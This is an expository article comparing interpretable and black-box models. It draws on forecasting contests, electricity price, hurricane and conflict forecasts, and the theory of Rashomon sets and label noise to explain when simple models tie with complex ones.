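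Since 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have compared such methods with more complex ones in public contests called the M competitions. In M4, held in 2018, teams forecast 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a plain average of the forecasts from three kinds of exponential smoothing. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and its error was nearly 10% lower than that of the average.

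Machine learning did much better in M5, held in 2020, where teams forecast daily sales at Walmart stores. Most top entries used LightGBM, and the winner's error was about 22% lower than that of the best exponential-smoothing benchmark, but only 7.5% of teams beat that benchmark. The Walmart data probably suited machine learning because the series were closely related, which let one model learn from thousands of products, and because they came with prices and a calendar of events. The M4 series had less in common and lacked such extra inputs. Researchers still test new models on data from the older contests, as in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026).

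By 2022 researchers had also designed many transformers for long forecasts, such as electricity use in each hour of the coming month. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) compared several of them with an "embarrassingly simple" linear model. One version, DLinear, works in three steps, which *EMForecaster* (2025) describes:

1. It averages the values around each point in the recent past to get a smooth trend.
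2. It subtracts the trend from the original values to get a remainder.
3. It multiplies the trend and the remainder by separate tables of weights and adds the results: forecast = W₁ × trend + W₂ × remainder.

Each forecast is therefore a weighted sum of past values. An analyst can plot the weights used to forecast noon tomorrow and see whether they peak at noon today and noon yesterday. Forecasting 96 values from the previous 96 takes two tables of 9,216 weights each. Because the moving average is a weighted sum, a single table could produce the same forecasts.

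DLinear beat many leading transformers on the standard benchmarks. According to *EMForecaster*, one reason may be that a transformer's attention step does not by itself account for the order of its inputs, which is crucial in a time series. The 2022 DLinear paper presents the model only as a baseline and notes that it handles change points, where a series starts to behave differently, poorly. The same weights apply before and after the change. The result showed that those transformers were weak, but it did not show how well a better network might do.

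Time-series foundation models have since provided much stronger competition. Developers pretrain them on many series, so, like tabular foundation models, they can handle new data without further training. GIFT-Eval, a common benchmark, has 97 test cases with 144,000 series from seven fields. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides its evaluation into eight categories and reports each method's error relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The table shows the lowest and highest relative errors on GIFT-Eval's short forecasts.

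| Method | Type | Lowest relative error | Highest relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 3.0 | Black box | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Chronos-2 | Black box | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Moirai 2 | Black box | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Naive | Transparent | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Seasonal naive | Transparent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear trend | Transparent | 1.11 | 2.04 |

TimesFM 3.0 reduces the seasonal naive error by 30% to 49%, depending on the category, and by 20% to 38% on medium-length forecasts. These gaps are large, but the transparent methods in the table are among the simplest forecasting methods, so the gap to the best transparent model is probably smaller.

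*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares stronger statistical methods, such as exponential smoothing, with eight deep-learning methods. The paper's own statistical method ranked above all the other statistical methods and four of the deep-learning methods. The other four deep-learning methods outranked every statistical method, though average ranks don't show by how much. The exact design of a foundation model seems to matter less. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), a fairly standard transformer had an average error on GIFT-Eval within about 2% of that of three leading foundation models, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

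### Electricity prices in Norway

Some price forecasts use a table of other inputs as well as past prices, which lets an explainable boosting machine (EBM) compete. In *Exploring the Interpretability of Forecasting Models for Energy Balancing Market*, Våle, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared an EBM with XGBoost on Norwegian data from 2021 to 2025. When electricity supply and demand don't match, Norway's grid operator pays producers to raise or lower their output at short notice. The researchers forecast the price of this service eight hours ahead in five zones, separately for increases and decreases, making ten series. The inputs included the spot price, set a day ahead, and forecasts of electricity consumption, hydropower, wind power and heating demand.

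The table shows the test results averaged over the ten series. The mean absolute error is the average size of a model's mistakes. The last two columns cover only the periods when the balancing price differed from the spot price.

| Model | Mean absolute error | R² | Error when price leaves spot | R² when price leaves spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last price | 10.4 | 0.33 | 12.9 | 0.15 |
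| XGBoost | 6.2 | 0.65 | 11.9 | 0.22 |
| EBM | 7.7 | 0.62 | 12.0 | 0.22 |

The EBM had a larger mean absolute error than the other model on nine of the ten series, and on four of them it did worse than repeating the last price. Våle and colleagues call the two models' accuracy comparable, which is fair for R², but R² depends on squared errors and so mostly reflects a few large price spikes.

The EBM's deficit comes almost entirely from uneventful periods. Between 57% and 79% of the time, depending on the series, the balancing price equals the spot price, so the correct answer is already among the inputs. XGBoost probably learned to copy the spot price under the right conditions, while the EBM kept adding small adjustments for the hour, the season and hydropower. Pairwise terms might have helped the EBM switch these adjustments off, but the formula that Våle and colleagues give for it has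 none.

When the price differs from the spot price, the two models perform equally well, but neither is useful. For decreases in output, repeating the last price gave a smaller mean absolute error than XGBoost in all five zones. These price differences follow from unexpected imbalances, and little information about them is available eight hours ahead, when the forecast is made. Våle and colleagues suggest adding inputs such as real-time limits on the grid. Until such inputs are added, the readable model is no worse a choice for the periods that carry the most financial risk, because the black box can't predict them either.

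### Hurricanes

Black boxes have their clearest advantage in weather forecasting. Until recently, the best forecasts came from "dynamical" models, which use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern how air moves and exchanges heat. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext is a neural network that learned instead from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric records and the histories of almost 5,000 storms (*WeatherNext*, 2026). It predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, then uses that prediction to make the next, up to 15 days ahead. A forecast takes less than a minute on one specialized chip, so forecasters can run 1,000 versions to see how widely the outcomes vary.

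On storms from 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind compares this gain to a decade of normal progress. DeepMind's model has kept its lead on live forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6, it predicted storms' paths better than every other publicly available model. At five days, it was up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

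One example is Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. One storm is limited evidence, but this result fits the season's averages.

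The comparison with the official forecast needs some care because the center's forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. Officials who order evacuations can't act on a path that jumps every six hours. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii had the lowest average error, but they jumped erratically before they settled.

AI also has a smaller advantage in predicting a storm's strength. DeepMind's model did only about as well as the official forecast, and the most accurate method was HCCA, a weighted blend of several models' forecasts that also corrects their known biases. Such a blend has readable weights but combines forecasts from models that aren't readable. The European weather center's AI model predicted strength less accurately than simple averages of past storms. Its developers have since introduced a correction that cut the error to a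 third when they applied it to 2025 storms.

Weather suits large networks partly because satellites, ground stations, balloons and aircraft measure the atmosphere around the world every day, so the inputs describe most of what will determine the next few days' weather. The archives also go back decades, and each forecast receives a clear score within two weeks. The same physical laws apply everywhere and at all times, so a pattern learned from Pacific typhoons can help forecast an Atlantic hurricane.

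Social forecasts lack most of these advantages. The surveys in the Fragile Families Challenge recorded nothing about events after the last interview. Traders can change a price by reacting to a forecast of it, whereas forecasting a storm does not change the storm.

Part of the black box's success also comes from physics. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center, quoted in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), points out that the AI models were trained on a baseline produced by physics-based models. Weather agencies fill gaps in instrument measurements, especially over oceans, by combining the measurements with a dynamical model, which produces a complete and physically consistent map of past weather.

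### Is a physics simulation interpretable?

If a dynamical model counts as interpretable, hurricanes are a case where a black box beats the best interpretable model. The dynamical model's equations fit on a page, and a meteorologist can explain why each term is there. But one forecast takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps over millions of boxes of air, and no person can follow how those steps lead to a particular storm track. A decision tree with ten thousand leaves has the same problem. The simulations also approximate processes smaller than a box, such as individual clouds, and modelers adjust these approximations to match observations.

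A simulation still has advantages over a neural network. Each number in it stands for a physical quantity at a known place. If a simulated storm turns north, a forecaster can find the gap in the high-pressure area that let it through on the pressure map. A scientist can also warm the simulated ocean by one degree and run the model again, and the same equations will still apply.

WeatherNext offers some of this too. It predicts the weather of the whole world at each step, so a forecaster can inspect its maps for the same gap. But nobody can explain why the network put the gap there, and its answer for a warmer ocean would depend on how well it extrapolates from its training data. Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail around its core, yet the network does it with data on a 28-kilometer grid. Google DeepMind calls the reason for this accuracy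 an open research question. The company has published the network's weights, so anyone can run it, but that does not make it interpretable.

A physics simulation is therefore best described as a model whose rules people can understand but whose results they can't trace. It is easier to question than a black box, but a person can't read it in full as they can a scorecard. Some hurricane models are readable. They predict a storm's behavior from simple facts such as its location and the date, using relationships found in past storms. These models are so much less accurate that forecasters use them as the minimum that any serious model must beat. WeatherNext's accuracy lead over them is even larger than its lead over the simulations.

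### Questions about world events

Another kind of forecasting estimates the probability of an event described in words, such as a government falling before June. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, tests AI systems on 500 questions about such events in each round. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from data series such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The rest are "market questions" from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

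The benchmark builds on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for events that happen and 0 for those that don't. It adjusts the result for the difficulty of the questions and converts it to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score))

Without the adjustment, answering 50% to everything gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of 50. Perfect forecasts score 100.

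The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, uses black boxes at every stage. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another language model weigh the reasoning.

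Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute measured its superforecasters only once, in 2024, and has since compared them with systems that keep improving. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. A contest on Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same current questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead had been 20 points.

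The simple rule of repeating the market's estimate does surprisingly well on market questions. Systems on ForecastBench's main leaderboard could follow it, because they see the market's estimate from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates how this rule would score.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
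|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Repeating the market price | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's baseline language models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none did significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters did in uncorrected tests. The rule of using the market price as the forecast is transparent, but its accuracy comes from the people who set the price, and nobody can see how they reached it. The rule also can't be used when there is no market.

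A transparent model that worked without a market price would need the same inputs for every question. A loan scorecard can give points for missed payments because every applicant has a payment record. But the number of seats a government holds in parliament helps predict whether it will fall, but not whether a company will release a product by March. There are also no past cases with the same inputs to estimate the points from. A language model can read the question, work out which facts matter and search for them, but nobody can follow those steps.

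An analyst could still use a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. If 12 of the last 60 governments in a similar position fell within six months, the base rate is 20%. The arithmetic is transparent, but the analyst has to decide what counts as a similar position, and that decision largely determines the answer.

Dataset questions are easier to put into a formula because each comes from a template and has a history. To estimate whether a share price will be higher in 30 days, a program can count how often it rose over past 30-day periods. AI systems are particularly strong on these questions, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the July preliminary leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models have an advantage on them because the questions involve looking up data and finding base rates. The July results compare AI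 with people, so they don't show how much a language model adds to a simple count.

Forecasting research is moving towards questions that are even harder to put in a table. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions as an open problem, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

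### Conflict forecasts from a fixed table

Researchers can forecast wars from a table of data. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, produces monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), the ViEWS team supplied 123 inputs for a public contest, covering past violence, politics, the economy, population and the environment for each country and month since 1990.

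Simple baselines are hard to beat at forecasting conflict deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, report that most models in an earlier contest did worse than a rule that always predicted no change in the number of deaths. A few did better, and the researchers consider complex models the best individual tools for predicting changes. Forecasting is difficult because 87% of country-months have no deaths, while a few have thousands.

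The newer contest asks for a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. Its main score, for which lower is better, is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the actual number, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A model that gives equal chances to 0 deaths and 100 deaths scores 25 whichever happens. A model that is certain of 0 scores 0 if there are no deaths and 100 if there are 100.

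Hegre and colleagues scored four simple benchmarks on past years.

| Benchmark | Average, 2018–2023 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's last 12 monthly totals, equally likely | 49.4 | 124.0 | 50.4 |
| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.2 | 120.3 | 52.7 |
| Always zero | 56.8 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
| The last recorded month continues | 158.2 | 131.0 | 679.0 |

The first benchmark is just a list of 12 numbers, and it has the best average. Assuming that the latest month's figures will continue is much riskier. The forecasts for 2023 used figures from October 2022, and the very high score for 2023 is probably due to the war in northern Ethiopia, where heavy fighting in October 2022 ended with a ceasefire in November.

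Several teams entered transparent models. One adjusts the number of past months it uses for each country. Another, ShapeFinder, finds earlier periods when deaths rose and fell in a similar way and averages what happened next. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) describes a version that compares 12 months of history and forecasts the next six. An analyst can look up the past conflicts behind a forecast and judge whether the resemblance is convincing. Other teams used random forests, boosted trees and transformers.

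Governments and aid agencies most want warning before a war starts, but a forecast can have a good average score and still fail to give it. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the 12-month list did slightly worse than always predicting zero. A country that has been peaceful for a year gets 12 zeros, so the list can never predict a new war there.

The scores also depend heavily on a few large wars. Between August 2024 and July 2025, 77 countries had at least one conflict death, but Ukraine alone had 57,166, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). Correctly predicting a small new conflict would therefore barely improve a model's average score. One black-box entry uses a random forest with 15 topics drawn from more than six million newspaper articles to detect earlier signs of conflict. To judge whether such a model's complexity is justified, evaluators would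 need to score it separately on countries at peace at the time of the forecast.

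## Why simple models tie with complex ones

An additive model matched neural networks on FICO's home-equity data, and logistic regression matched boosted trees at predicting high blood pressure. But on bird photographs and hurricane tracks, no model that a person can read in full is nearly as accurate as the best neural networks. The leading explanation for the ties comes from a group led by Rudin at Duke University, which argues that when outcomes are hard to predict, many different models are about equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple.

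### The Rashomon set

Breiman noticed that many different equations often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into something researchers can measure. For a class of models F, the Rashomon set is

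{f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ}

Here L is the loss on the training data, "best" is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a margin the analyst chooses. If the best decision tree misclassifies 30% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 31%.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to the set. If 200 of 100,000 possible trees are within the margin, the ratio is 0.2%. Models with decimal weights can't be counted, so researchers compare volumes instead.

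Models in the set can differ greatly. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, 2024) took several models with similar accuracy on the FICO data and scrambled one input at a time to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling the external risk estimate raised the boosted trees' loss by 18%, but the two-layer additive model's by only 1%. Logistic regression depended most on the share of available credit that applicants were using, which the two-layer model barely needed. The researchers also found a decision tree with seven leaves that was about 72% accurate, practically the same as boosted trees and a GAM with no interaction terms.

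### Why a large set should contain a simple model

As an artificial example, suppose a complex class has 100,000 models, 1% of which are good, and someone picks 526 of the 100,000 at random and calls them "simple". The chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.5%. If 0.1% of the complex class were good, it would take a random sample of 5,156 to be equally confident of including a good one.

Real simple models are not a random sample of the class, and they could all be in a part of it where every model is poor. Semenova and colleagues therefore give a second proof that replaces random sampling with two assumptions, closeness and smoothness. Closeness means that every good complex model has a simple model whose predictions differ from its own by no more than a fixed amount. Smoothness means that a small change in predictions changes the loss only slightly.

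We can picture the good models, called the Rashomon set, as a region in the space of possible models. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within a fixed distance. If a ball with that radius fits inside the region, the simple model nearest its center is also in the region, so it is good. If ten such balls fit without overlapping, there are at least ten good simple models. A larger Rashomon set can hold larger balls, so the simple models don't have to be as close to the complex ones.

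This proof depends heavily on how closely simple models can approximate complex ones. If the approximation were almost perfect, a simple model would be nearly as accurate as the best complex model even if the Rashomon set were small. Even a large set may contain no simple model if the approximation is poor. Rudin and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a close approximation because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones and any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single deeper tree.

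But that single tree may be far too large to read. For example, a scorecard can express the rule "predict default when at least five of ten conditions hold" in ten lines worth one point each, but a decision tree needs at least 462 leaves to give the same answers. An analyst who tried only trees would wrongly conclude that no simple model was accurate. Similarly, a GAM without pairwise terms did badly on bike rentals, where the inputs interact strongly.

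Rudin accepts that the simpler class must be able to represent the complex one well enough. She proposes using GAMs and optimized trees, and Rudin and colleagues recommend adding pairwise terms when a dataset needs them. These options make it more plausible that a simple model can perform nearly as well as a complex one, but they also make that claim harder to refute, since a critic who finds a gap may have tried the wrong simple class.

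Analysts also can't check in advance that a simple model will do well on new cases. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the whole population, which nobody observes, so they suggest using similar performance across standard algorithms as an indirect sign. In their experiments, most standard algorithms performed similarly on datasets with large Rashomon sets, and accurate simple models existed for those datasets. An analyst can therefore run several standard algorithms, which is quick, and start the slower search for a simple model if the algorithms tie. A tie is not conclusive, since a random forest and boosted trees might tie because both use an interaction that a scorecard can't represent.

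### How noise makes models look alike

Outcome noise is the variation in the outcome that remains when all the recorded inputs are known. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that it explains why Rashomon sets are often large. The simplest kind of noise flips a share ρ of yes-or-no labels at random. Suppose a model's error rate is e on the original labels. On the noisy labels, it is wrong if it was wrong before and the label stayed the same, or if it was right before and the label flipped:

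noisy error = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = (1 − 2ρ)e + ρ

If 30% of labels are flipped (ρ = 0.3), a model with 5% error has a measured error of 32%, and a model with 10% error has a measured error of 34%. The gap falls from five points to two, so with a margin of three points the worse model now belongs to the Rashomon set. If half the cases are positive, AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 similarly fall to about 0.68 and 0.66. A 30% noise rate is high but not unrealistic, since label noise in real datasets ranges from 8% to 38.5% in studies the researchers cite.

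The better model still has an advantage, but it is harder to detect. If an analyst tests each model on a separate sample of 1,000 cases, a gap between 5% and 10% is about four times its standard error. A gap between 32% and 34% is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily produce such a gap or hide a real one.

### From noise to a simpler model

Semenova and colleagues describe a path with four steps:

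1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from one sample of cases to another.
2. Performance on the training data then becomes a less reliable guide to performance on new cases, so models overfit more easily.
3. The analyst notices the overfitting through cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models, or penalizes complexity more heavily.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one, so an even simpler model is likely to do well too.

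A standard result in learning theory shows why a simpler class helps. If a class H has a finite number of models, |H|, and there are n training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no model's error on new cases exceeds its training error by more than

√((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.07 for a class of 2^10 (1,024) models, so a model with a training error of 20% will probably have an error of at most 27% on new cases. For a class of 2^1000 models, the limit is about 0.59, which is too large to be useful because guessing is wrong only half the time. The larger class would need about 70,000 cases to bring the limit down to 0.07. Large models often do much better than these worst-case limits.

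The formula does not account for noise, so Semenova and colleagues prove a version whose main term grows with the standard deviation of the loss. A model with error e has a loss variance of e(1 − e), which is 0.048 at 5% error and 0.218 at 32%. Flipping 30% of the labels would raise a model's error from 5% to 32% and roughly double the main term if nothing else changed.

The evidence for the four steps is uneven:

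| Step | What the researchers prove | What they observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Loss varies more | Several kinds of label noise increase the variance of a model's loss | – |
| 2. Models overfit more | An upper limit on overfitting rises with the variance | Training and validation accuracy moved apart as noise rose on four datasets |
| 3. Analyst simplifies | – | Cross-validation chose shallower CART trees, and fewer trees for boosted ensembles |
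| 4. Rashomon ratio rises | Shallower trees have higher ratios, under assumptions about their leaves and inputs | Simpler classes had higher ratios on 19 datasets |

The proof for step 2 is weaker than it looks, because a higher limit on overfitting doesn't mean that overfitting increases. The researchers say that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, but they prove it directly for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, when the noise is in the inputs.

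Step 3 leaves another gap, because the path explains why noise favors smaller models but not why those models would be small enough to read. An analyst who cuts a boosted ensemble from 500 trees to 100 has chosen a simpler model, but nobody can read 100 trees. To get from smaller models to readable ones, Semenova and colleagues rely on the earlier proof about balls of models, so the closeness assumption matters here too.

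### How much simpler

Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculate how much noise simplifies the best model. Recall that algorithms for sparse trees minimize the error plus a penalty λ for each leaf. On noisy labels they minimize

(1 − 2ρ)e + ρ + λ × (number of leaves)

Dropping the constant ρ and dividing by (1 − 2ρ) gives

e + (λ / (1 − 2ρ)) × (number of leaves)

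Training on noisy labels is therefore equivalent to training on clean labels with a larger penalty. If λ is 0.01 and ρ is 0.3, the effective penalty is 0.025. An extra leaf must now cut the error on clean labels by 2.5 percentage points, instead of 1, to be worth adding. The same calculation works for rule lists and scorecards trained with a penalty on length.

In experiments on re-offending and credit data, Boner and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the training labels. The best trees shrank roughly as predicted, while their accuracy on the original test labels stayed very stable. Their conference slides list eight such datasets on which trees with four to ten leaves match black boxes, including the FICO data, where five leaves are enough.

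The calculation assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, but some borrowers' futures are much more uncertain than others'. Its result is also an average over many possible sets of flips, so a small dataset with one set of flips may behave differently. The experiments show what happens when researchers add noise, but they can't prove that the noise already in the data caused the original ties.

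### Noisy and non-noisy problems

Rudin uses this theory to divide prediction problems into two kinds. In noisy problems, the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as when two people with identical records apply for parole and only one is arrested again. In non-noisy problems, the input determines the answer, as when the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a chair. Neural networks, she writes, "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, "because they can't". In the abstract of her talk *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, she says that adding complexity "simply cannot work" in many cases.

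The division fits the ties on re-arrest and the FICO data, and networks' lead on bird photographs. But simple models can also tie on problems with little noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that almost any method can separate classes that are far apart, as in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Counting words likewise nearly matched a language model at sorting research papers by field.

A simple model is most likely to fail when there is no noise and a complicated function determines the labels. Rudin and colleagues note that anyone who tries to explain a finished black box with a simpler model faces this situation. The black box always gives the same output for the same input, so the explanation has to reproduce a complicated function. A simple model trained on the real outcomes only has to predict them as well as the black box does, and it may do so while disagreeing with the black box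 on many individual cases.

The division also depends on which inputs are available. A borrower's job loss looks random to a lender with only a credit file, but a bank that sees the salary payments stop can predict its effects. If such records halved the noise in the earlier example, from ρ = 0.3 to 0.15, the two models' errors would be 18.5% and 22%, and the gap would widen from 2 percentage points to 3.5. Nubank's results follow this pattern, since its neural networks clearly beat boosted trees only when they also used customers' transaction data.

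Boner and colleagues reply that future data will probably resemble today's, and that the best current methods are already close to the maximum accuracy possible with this type of data. Rudin could add that analysts can also give the new inputs to a simple model. These are good replies for a court that knows little more than a defendant's age and criminal record. They are weaker for a bank that already holds years of transactions, because someone would first have to turn those records into inputs that a scorecard can use.

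### When a constraint costs accuracy

The theory from Rudin's group explains why simple models can tie. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, ask more generally when interpretability costs accuracy. They avoid defining interpretability and treat it as a constraint, so that a learning algorithm may choose only from a subset of the models it could otherwise use. A model's error then has two parts:

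error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, which an algorithm with unlimited data could find. Estimation error is the extra error from having limited data. Restricting the class can never reduce approximation error, but it often reduces estimation error. Total error falls if estimation error drops by more than approximation error rises, as these invented figures show.

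| Training data | Complex class: approximation + estimation | Simple class: approximation + estimation | Effect of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 10% + 8% = 18% | 12% + 3% = 15% | Gains 3 points |
| Moderate | 10% + 4% = 14% | 12% + 2% = 14% | None |
| Plenty | 10% + 0.5% = 10.5% | 12% + 0.2% = 12.2% | Costs 1.7 points |

A tie on a small dataset may therefore disappear as the data grow. It will last only if the simple class has almost the same approximation error as the complex one. That condition seems to hold for conventional credit files. FICO's analysts had millions of them, so estimation error should have been small for every method, yet the black boxes barely improved on the scorecards.

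Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why simplicity helps less on problems with little noise. The estimation error usually shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of training cases and C is the capacity of the class, a measure of how many different patterns it can fit. If the class contains a nearly perfect model, the error can shrink much faster, in proportion to C/n. With 10,000 training cases, and ignoring constants, a simple class with a capacity of 10 that can't fit the problem has an estimation error of about 0.032. For a complex class with a capacity of 100 that fits it almost perfectly, the estimation error is about 0.01. The simple class is worse on both parts of the error, which supports Rudin's view that image recognition is a different kind of problem.

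A constraint can also make a good model harder to find. One example is requiring a rule to have the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. Computer scientists have proved that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no fast algorithm can always find an accurate rule of this form, even when one exists. A fast algorithm can find an equally accurate rule if it is allowed to write the rule as a long list of three-part conditions. But with 20 inputs there are 64,000 possible conditions to choose from, so the algorithm can return an unreadable rule even though a readable one exists.

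Rudin and colleagues agree that interpretable models are harder to design, but say modern algorithms handle most problems of reasonable size in minutes. Their seven-leaf tree for the FICO data took 8.1 seconds.

Some theoretical results seem to contradict the claim that there is often no trade-off. Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, proves within a formal framework that a more complex classifier can always improve on a simple one in both fairness and accuracy, though the improvement could be tiny. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) offers a more practical definition, in which a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Whether the set contains one depends on the margin θ.

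### Knowledge from outside the dataset

The argument from noise compares models that learn from the same table and nothing else. A pretrained model has already learned from other data, which changes the calculation. The formula for overfitting counts every model in a class equally, so a large class always looks risky. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) presents a version that instead gives each model h a prior probability P(h), fixed before anyone looks at the training data. When the loss is between 0 and 1, the limit becomes

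√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose a class has 2^1000 models, but pretraining has assigned a prior probability of 1 in 1,024 to the model the algorithm chooses. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the limit is again 0.07, the same as for a class of only 1,024 models. A huge network can thus avoid overfitting on a small table if pretraining has made it favor the right kinds of pattern. If the prior matches the task poorly, the formula still holds but the limit is looser.

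This may be why tabular foundation models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). Their gains extend to noisy problems such as predicting loan defaults, where Baesens and colleagues found that the best foundation models had a broad lead that did not come from a few unusual datasets. The gains are less consistent in medicine. Cannistraci and Vogt report that TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on a breast cancer dataset (AUC 0.995 against 0.988) but not on the hospital dataset SUPPORT2 (0.979 against 0.981).

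Rudin could reply that pretraining may make a good model easier to find, but that other models could be just as good. Noise limits how accurate any model can be, and a simple model might come as close to that limit as the network if an analyst knew which one to choose. FICO's scorecards for rare defaults support this reply, because they nearly matched a tree ensemble once analysts fitted them to the ensemble's scores.

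The same approach might work with a foundation model, but only if a simple model can come close to the patterns the network has learned. The loan-default comparison didn't test this, because it included no scorecard or GAM trained on TabPFN-3's predictions.

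## Whether task features predict the accuracy gap

If noise, scarce data and weak interactions explain why simple models tie with complex ones, a hospital or lender should be able to predict from a new task's features whether an interpretable model will be accurate enough. One can test this by comparing the cases already described, or by searching for patterns across dozens or hundreds of benchmark datasets, as several research teams have done. Neither approach has produced a rule reliable enough to replace fitting both kinds of model and comparing them.

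### The cases side by side

The first five tasks in this table involve determining a fact that already exists. The next seven are forecasts, and the last, writing text, doesn't fit neatly into either group. Inputs count as meaningful if an expert could interpret each one alone, as they could a missed payment but not a pixel. The ratings for noise, interactions and shifting conditions are rough judgments, because nobody has measured these features on a common scale. "Hybrid" means a large network followed by a readable final step.

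| Task | Meaningful inputs | Closed list | Outcome noise | Data | Strong interactions | Conditions shift | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of death, four countries | Yes | Yes | High | 12,535 deaths | Few | Between countries | None |
| Cause of death, South Africa | Yes | Yes | High | 3,999 deaths | Some | Between countries | 20 points |
| Field of a research paper | Yes | Yes | Low | Thousands of papers | Few | Little | 0.2 points |
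| Kind of answer a question needs | Partly | Yes | Low | 6,000 questions | Many | Little | 27 points |
| Bird species | No | Yes | Low | Thousands of photos | Many | With the background | 2–4 points for hybrids |
| Loan default (FICO challenge) | Yes | Yes | High | 10,000 applicants | Few | With the economy | None |
| Re-arrest | Yes | Yes | High | 7,000 people | Few | Between places | None |
| Life outcomes at 15 | Yes | For some | Very high | 2,100 families | Few | Unclear | Slight |
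| Death from pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Moderate | 14,199 patients | Few | With treatment | None |
| Breast cancer within five years | No | Yes | High | 210,819 exams | Many | Between hospitals | 0.05 AUC for a hybrid |
| Electricity balancing price | Yes | No | High | About four years | Some | Yes | 24% larger error, similar R² |
| Hurricane tracks | No | No | Low for a few days | 20 terabytes | Many | Little | Very large |
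| Next word of a text | Yes | Yes | High | Trillions of words | Many | Little | Very large |

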